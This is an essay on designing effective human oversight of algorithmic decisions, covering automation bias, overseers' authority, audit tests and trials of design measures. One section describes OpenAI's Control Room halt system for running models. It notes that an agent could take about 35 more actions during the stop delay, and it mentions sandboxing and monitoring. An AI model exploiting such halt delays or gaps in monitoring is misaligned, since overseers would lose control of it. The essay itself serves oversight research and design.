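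The paper's examples involve two different problems. In 2020, the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. In Durham, police officers made the final decision on whether to charge suspects or send them to a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed a computer's estimate of the risk of reoffending. A law that gave overseers authority would have helped Ofqual's advisers but changed nothing in Durham, where the officers already had it. The fact that officers often followed the computer doesn't prove there was a problem, because they would also do so if its estimates were usually good.

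For cases like Durham, the EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) suggests that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were operating alone and set up oversight accordingly. This is close to the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, although the paper does not aim to interpret the law. The paper also makes the assumption it warns against, at least in its definitions. A footnote in the PDF edition describes an operator as someone properly trained who "has enough authority to override the system's decisions", but many people with that job title would not meet this description.

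### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world and found that they rely on people to judge an algorithm's output reliably and correct its mistakes, which people mostly cannot do. The experiments on automation bias largely support him.

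His more serious charge is that the policies make bad systems acceptable. A welfare office might hesitate to let an unreliable algorithm cut people's benefits. If the law allows the algorithm as long as a caseworker signs off, the office can buy it, point to the caseworker as a safeguard and blame her when something goes wrong. Without the oversight rule, somebody might have asked whether the office should use the algorithm at all.

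Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the agency's case and approve or reject it.

Defenders of oversight rules accept much of his evidence but draw a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux agrees that overseers can be incompetent or have bad incentives. He argues that democracies have long had the same problem with officials and have dealt with it by building institutions that do not depend on trusting any one of them. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price warn that carelessly combining people and machines can make decisions worse, but they also point out that people in automated processes serve purposes besides correcting errors. Someone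 who has lost a job or a benefit may want to be heard by another person and may need to know who is answerable for the decision. A reviewer who catches few mistakes could still provide both.

Green's charge is most convincing against a law that the clerk could satisfy, because such a law would only give the bank a safeguard to advertise. It is less convincing against Article 22 as the Amsterdam court applied it. Uber pointed to its reviewers, but the court looked at what they had done and rejected the defence. By then, though, the drivers had already lost their accounts, and had to go to court to find out why. Green's proposal would put the burden of proof on the organisation before anyone was harmed. A government could adopt both this proposal and a right to human review. The proposal would be harder to extend to private companies, which do not normally need public approval to buy software.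 Under the AI Act, most builders of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance before selling them.

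## How can oversight be designed so that the people in it can decide?

Green proposes that organisations should have to prove that their oversight works. To do so, they would need to know what an overseer must have to do the job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derives four conditions from it: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

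### Four conditions and how they fail

An overseer has causal power if she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that does not work or an objection form that nobody reads gives her no such power. Sterz and colleagues distinguish these "pseudo-options" from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line. Time pressure can also remove this power, for example if the override button appears for only a fraction of a second.

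Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well. Suppose the bank's risk officer receives one figure a month, the share of loans that went bad. If the lending model starts to reject nearly every farmer, that figure may not change, because rejected applicants cannot default. She would then have no sign that she should suspend the model, even though she has the power to do so.

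Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can destroy it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of driverless vehicles in a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Telling that person to concentrate would not help much, because the job itself causes the inattention.

An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other interests. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software could override its outputs to disadvantage applicants of colour. In less extreme cases, some overseers change outputs just to feel needed.

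According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. So if the bank gives its clerk neither power nor information, it has no good reason to blame her for a bad loan. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash.

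The four conditions do not require authority. A well-meaning intruder in the bank's servers could meet all of them. A reviewer who would lose her job for overruling the software might also count as having causal power, since she could still overrule it.

Later work goes some way towards filling this gap. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The participants kept the four conditions, and concluded that organisations must keep measuring and adjusting their oversight because nobody gets it right at the first attempt. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of the seminar, turns the conditions into questions about a particular job:

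- Does the overseer have the right information, in time to use it?
- Can she notice the important signs among everything else on the screen?
- Does she interpret them correctly?
- Is she able to act, which includes having permission, skill and willingness?
- Is the intervention practical at that moment?

The last question matters even for people with clear authority. If suspending the lending model means turning away every customer until Monday, the risk officer will rarely do it. The bank could make that authority much easier to use by keeping a few staff who can assess loans by hand.

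### Why a required approver is not yet an overseer

Baum and Laux see a problem with the bank training the clerk, letting her refuse loans and calling her its overseer. An overseer checks a process from outside, but someone whose approval the process needs is part of it. The clerk's job is to keep loans moving, so every loan she holds up makes her look worse at it.

The two roles can also require different decisions. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the hiring software. If she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people the software ranks lower, she cannot fully meet both duties.

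Working closely with a system can also affect a person's judgement. Baum and Laux imagine a clinician who has used an early-warning system in intensive care for so long that she has come to recognise danger the way it does. She can still override it, but her opinion is no longer an independent check.

Baum and Laux therefore want organisations to keep the roles strictly separate, ideally by giving them to different people. If the only plausible overseer is the person who already does the approving, they suggest adding an independent layer above her. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes three layers, which at the bank could be a clerk who checks single loans, a risk officer who looks for patterns across thousands, and a compliance officer who checks that the lending is legal. The risk officer could notice that the model rejects farmers twice as often as shopkeepers, which the clerk would probably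 never learn from individual files.

Extra overseers can also make oversight worse if each relies on the others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* found this danger with two official overseers when it applied its framework to a hiring system. Each layer of oversight needs a named person and a written statement of when that person must act.

Baum and Laux also suggest showing approvers where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. The bank could have the clerk decide some applications before she sees the model's answers, then discuss with her any differences between her decisions and the model's. Such measures reduce the conflict between the roles but don't remove it. Manheim and Homewood accept in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) that a person in the loop can have effective control, but only if the designers intend it and can give a substantive argument that their arrangement achieves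 it.

### What three reviewers can do in 18 hours

Suppose the bank replaces the clerk with three reviewers who may change any decision. Together they must check 1,000 of the model's decisions, 50 of which are wrong. If each reviewer has six hours, they can spend about 65 seconds on each decision. If they catch 10% of the errors at that speed, they catch five.

In the same 18 hours, the reviewers could study 108 cases for ten minutes each. Suppose the bank selects those cases by warning signs, such as missing documents or an unusual income, and they contain 20 of the errors. If the reviewers catch 70% of these, they catch 14.

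| How the reviewers spend 18 hours | Errors in the cases they study | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases, 65 seconds each | 50 | 10% | 5 | 45 |
| 108 selected cases, ten minutes each | 20 | 70% | 14 | 36 |
| 108 random cases, ten minutes each | About 5 | 70% | About 4 | About 46 |
| 108 selected cases, but extra time helps less | 20 | 25% | 5 | 45 |

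The result depends on which cases are selected and how much the extra time helps. If the cases were chosen at random, the reviewers would catch slightly fewer errors than if they rushed through every case. At a 70% catch rate, the selected cases must contain at least eight errors for the reviewers to beat the five they would find by rushing. If they could catch 28% of errors at 65 seconds per case, they would find 14 by checking every case, and selecting cases would not help.

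Selection is hardest when the model is confidently wrong, because nothing about the case looks odd. If the bank selects cases by the model's confidence, it will miss these errors. It could use 20 of the 108 places for random cases, which would reduce the expected number of errors caught from 14 to about 12. Over 50 batches, the reviewers would study 1,000 random cases and learn what kinds of error the selection misses.

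The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that reviewers never change a correct decision to a wrong one. If they did this to 2% of the correct decisions they saw, checking everything would add 19 errors, more than the five they fixed. Studying only the selected cases would add about two.

Under the selective plan, no person looks at the other 892 cases, and 30 wrong decisions go through with no chance of correction. The bank should tell customers this and give those affected an easy way to ask for a review. For some decisions, such as suspending a platform worker in the EU, the law requires a person to decide every case, so the organisation would have to hire more reviewers.

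### Five rights to put in writing

Reviewers with enough time still need to know what they may decide. An organisation can write down five rights and name who holds each. Different people can hold different rights.

| Right | What to write down | A test an auditor could run |
|---|---|---|
| Change a case | Who may change a decision, and whether anyone may change it back | Plant errors, then check whether corrections reach the final outcome |
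| Change the rule | Who may alter a cut-off or an instruction, and how others can propose it | Follow the last 20 proposals from the person who made them to the decision |
| Stop the system | Who may order a halt, and what staff do in the meantime | Hold an unannounced drill and time it |
| Refuse without penalty | Which refusals the organisation protects, including mistaken ones made in good faith | Compare the pay, ratings and dismissals of people who often overrode the system with those of people who rarely did |
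| Get an answer | Who must reply to a reported problem, and by when | Submit reports and check whether the replies give reasons |

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) defines a "real query" to a person as one where different answers can lead to different outputs. An auditor can use this definition to test whether a reviewer has the right to change a case. The auditor could run one loan file twice in a test copy of the system, with the reviewer approving it once and refusing it once. If the customer gets the loan both times, the reviewer has no power over the case.

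Chiodo and colleagues do not count a halt as an output, so they classify a person who can only stop the system as a trivial monitor. That label would understate the risk officer's role, since she can prevent thousands of bad loan decisions even though she cannot rewrite any. The researchers acknowledge that a power to stop may be crucial for safety.

Planted errors show whether reviewers notice problems and can correct them. The auditor should mix in unusual cases that the model got right, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A small test leaves a lot of doubt. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%, whereas catching 140 of 200 would narrow the range to about 63% to 76%. The bank should tell reviewers that it plants cases, and keep those cases from affecting real customers.

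The override rate, the share of decisions that reviewers change, is much easier to collect but proves little on its own. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 cases with 50 errors, and each changes 50 decisions. The first changes the 50 wrong decisions and leaves no errors. The second picks at random, so on average she corrects 2.5 errors and creates 47.5 new ones, leaving 95. Both have an override rate of 5%. A rate near zero is just as ambiguous, because the reviewer could be someone who never reads the files or someone careful whose system is rarely wrong.

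It is more useful to know how many overrides were right and what happened afterwards to the reviewers who made them. If reviewers whose overrides were mostly correct still received worse ratings than colleagues who approved everything, they would have good reason to stop overriding. In a team of three, such a difference could easily be due to chance, so the auditor should also interview the reviewers and anyone who has left.

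### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks models running across the company's research computers, including agents in training and testing. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The people who can order a halt have authority, but routine operation doesn't depend on their using it. A training run continues without their approval, just as the bank's loans go out while the risk officer does nothing. OpenAI designed Control Room to survive failures elsewhere in its infrastructure. If Control Room itself fails, the models stop producing output. The models can therefore run only while the stop machinery works, but nobody has to press anything to keep them running.

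The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and agree on what to do. An agent that takes one action a second could take 35 more before it stops. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI also keeps models in sandboxes, or closed test environments, during research and closely monitors the models its staff use.

Baum and Laux think that when a system acts too fast for anyone to follow, people may do better to set limits in advance, then revise them after inspecting what the system did. For example, someone who forbids an agent to spend more than $500 has authority over its purchases even while she sleeps.

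A fast off switch is of little use if the people who see the danger are not allowed to order a halt. An auditor should ask who can give that order at three in the morning, and what happened to the last person who stopped a run that turned out to be harmless.

### Trials of design measures

Changing when people see the AI's answer can make them check it more carefully. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion at once with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. An organisation that chooses software by user satisfaction may therefore reject the designs that help most.

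People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. This is a reason to give the bank's reviewers a selection of files with more errors, and to plant some. The size of the effect may be quite different for loan files than for pictures.

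An alert can tell a person that the software disagrees and still leave the decision to them. *Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection in Population-Based Mammography Screening* (Nora Eisemann and colleagues, 2025) studied breast cancer screening in Germany. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. The radiologist could still reject the alert. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses among about 260,000 women.

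Better interfaces helped the tutors less in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, a three-month study at a German university. Eight tutors reviewed an AI learning assistant that 159 students used in a statistics course. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. Most tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference.

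In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now choose which conversations to review, save them for later, share them with one another, receive feedback on their comments and send messages to students. For the first time, the researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions.

Seven of the eight tutors then gave higher ratings for mastery (roughly, how well they understood the task and what they achieved by it), and the eighth gave the same rating. Ratings for connection with other people stayed the same or fell for all but one tutor, although tutors said they liked sharing conversations. The study cannot show which change helped, because it had only eight people, made six changes at once and had no comparison group. It also measured the tutors' experience but not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

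The tutors remained unsure whether their comments mattered, and the researchers concluded that no interface could fix this. The tutors needed to see their comments change the assistant, which is close to the right to an answer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, connects this to the four conditions. Designers can make good intentions more likely by making the work satisfying, though they cannot stop someone with bad intentions from overseeing badly.

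### Can human authority make results worse?

Giving people more authority could make decisions worse if the system is usually right and people overrule it for bad reasons. The best-known evidence for this is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

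On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, a small but meaningful loss of about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in tasks where people had to make a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed signs of a gain. Combining people and AI improved the results when the people were better to begin with, and made them worse when the AI was better.

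People working with AI did beat people working alone. A hospital that adds AI to its doctors' work can therefore expect better results on average, but it might do better still by letting the AI decide whenever it is more accurate. AI has improved greatly since the experiments, which date from 2020 to mid-2023, so it probably now outperforms people at many more tasks, and the objection has become stronger.

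Newer trials have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors were free to ignore good advice and often seem to have done so. But somebody had already examined these patients and written down the relevant facts, so the trial did not test a large part of a doctor's work.

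Restricting people's choices can even improve accuracy. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024), Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez tested software that offered people a shortlist of possible answers. In a study with 2,751 participants, people performed better when they had to choose from the shortlist than when they could also choose an answer outside it.

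Other studies found that people improved the results. In the German screening programme, radiologists who used the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who didn't, and did not call back more women for further tests. This was not a randomised trial, because the radiologists chose when to use the software, but the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied an American child-abuse hotline where a fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule a score.

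The hotline staff had information beyond the score, including what callers told them. This suggests giving people the final say over individual cases when they know something the system does not. When they see only the same data as a more accurate system, the organisation should be much more cautious about letting them override the system, and should check whether their changes help.

The objection applies mainly to the right to change a case, and much less to the other four rights. A risk officer who can suspend the model does not reduce its accuracy on ordinary days. A reviewer who reports a bad rule and gets an answer does not change any decision until somebody has examined the report.

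The experiments also measured performance against a standard that the researchers had fixed in advance. Somebody has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can measure accuracy. For example, whether a bank should lend to people who always pay late but pay in full depends partly on what the bank owes its customers, and more accurate predictions do not settle that. Whoever has the right to change the rule should also decide what counts as an error. A system has no special claim to make that decision just because it predicts defaults better than any employee.

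### Rights for labellers and data sources

Labellers and the people whose data trained a model can seldom oversee it. The bank's labeller has left by the time the model makes its first decision, and the past customer does not know the model exists. Giving them the five rights over the running system would make little sense. If each of the 200,000 past customers could stop the model, any one of them could prevent everybody else from getting a loan.

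Labellers have knowledge that developers need, because they are often the first to discover that an instruction does not fit the cases. They should be able to report this and get an answer, and to record a disagreement instead of forcing a case into the wrong category. They also need a right to refuse disturbing or apparently unlawful material without losing work, a right that Sama's staff lacked when they labelled footage from Meta's glasses. Someone other than the client should review disputes over rejected work, since the client saves money by rejecting it.

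These rights cover the labellers' own work. To have a say in how the finished model behaves, they would have to be a representative sample and have the developer's consent, which are Coyne's conditions for authority.

An auditor could test the labellers' rights by adding an instruction that nobody can sensibly apply. The auditor would then record how many people reported it, how long they waited for a reply, and whether they still received work the following month.

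Data sources benefit most from rights that apply before training. They should be able to find out that a developer wants their work or records, refuse some uses, and correct mistakes. The case for refusal is stronger for a private loan file than for a public article about wounds, because the customer gave the bank her details for only one purpose. To check whether a developer honors refusals, an auditor could publish a page containing a unique sentence, opt out, and search for that sentence in the developer's next training set.

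If the past customer applies for another loan, she becomes someone the model judges. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that people can suffer the consequences of an AI system without having operated it or given it any authority. They argue that such people need their own channels for notice, contestation and remedy. The customer would need to know that a model had assessed her, have a way to challenge the result, and get the loan or compensation if the bank was wrong. She would need this whether or not her old file had helped to train the model.

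Outsiders can also find faults that an organisation's own overseers miss. Langer and colleagues report that, at the Dagstuhl seminar, Motahhare Eslami described how users investigate and document harm from algorithms, and presented WeAudit, a platform that helps them do it together. These users supply evidence, much like the labeller who reports a bad instruction. A company could give them some authority by agreeing in advance to suspend the system after a certain number of confirmed reports, until an independent reviewer has examined it.
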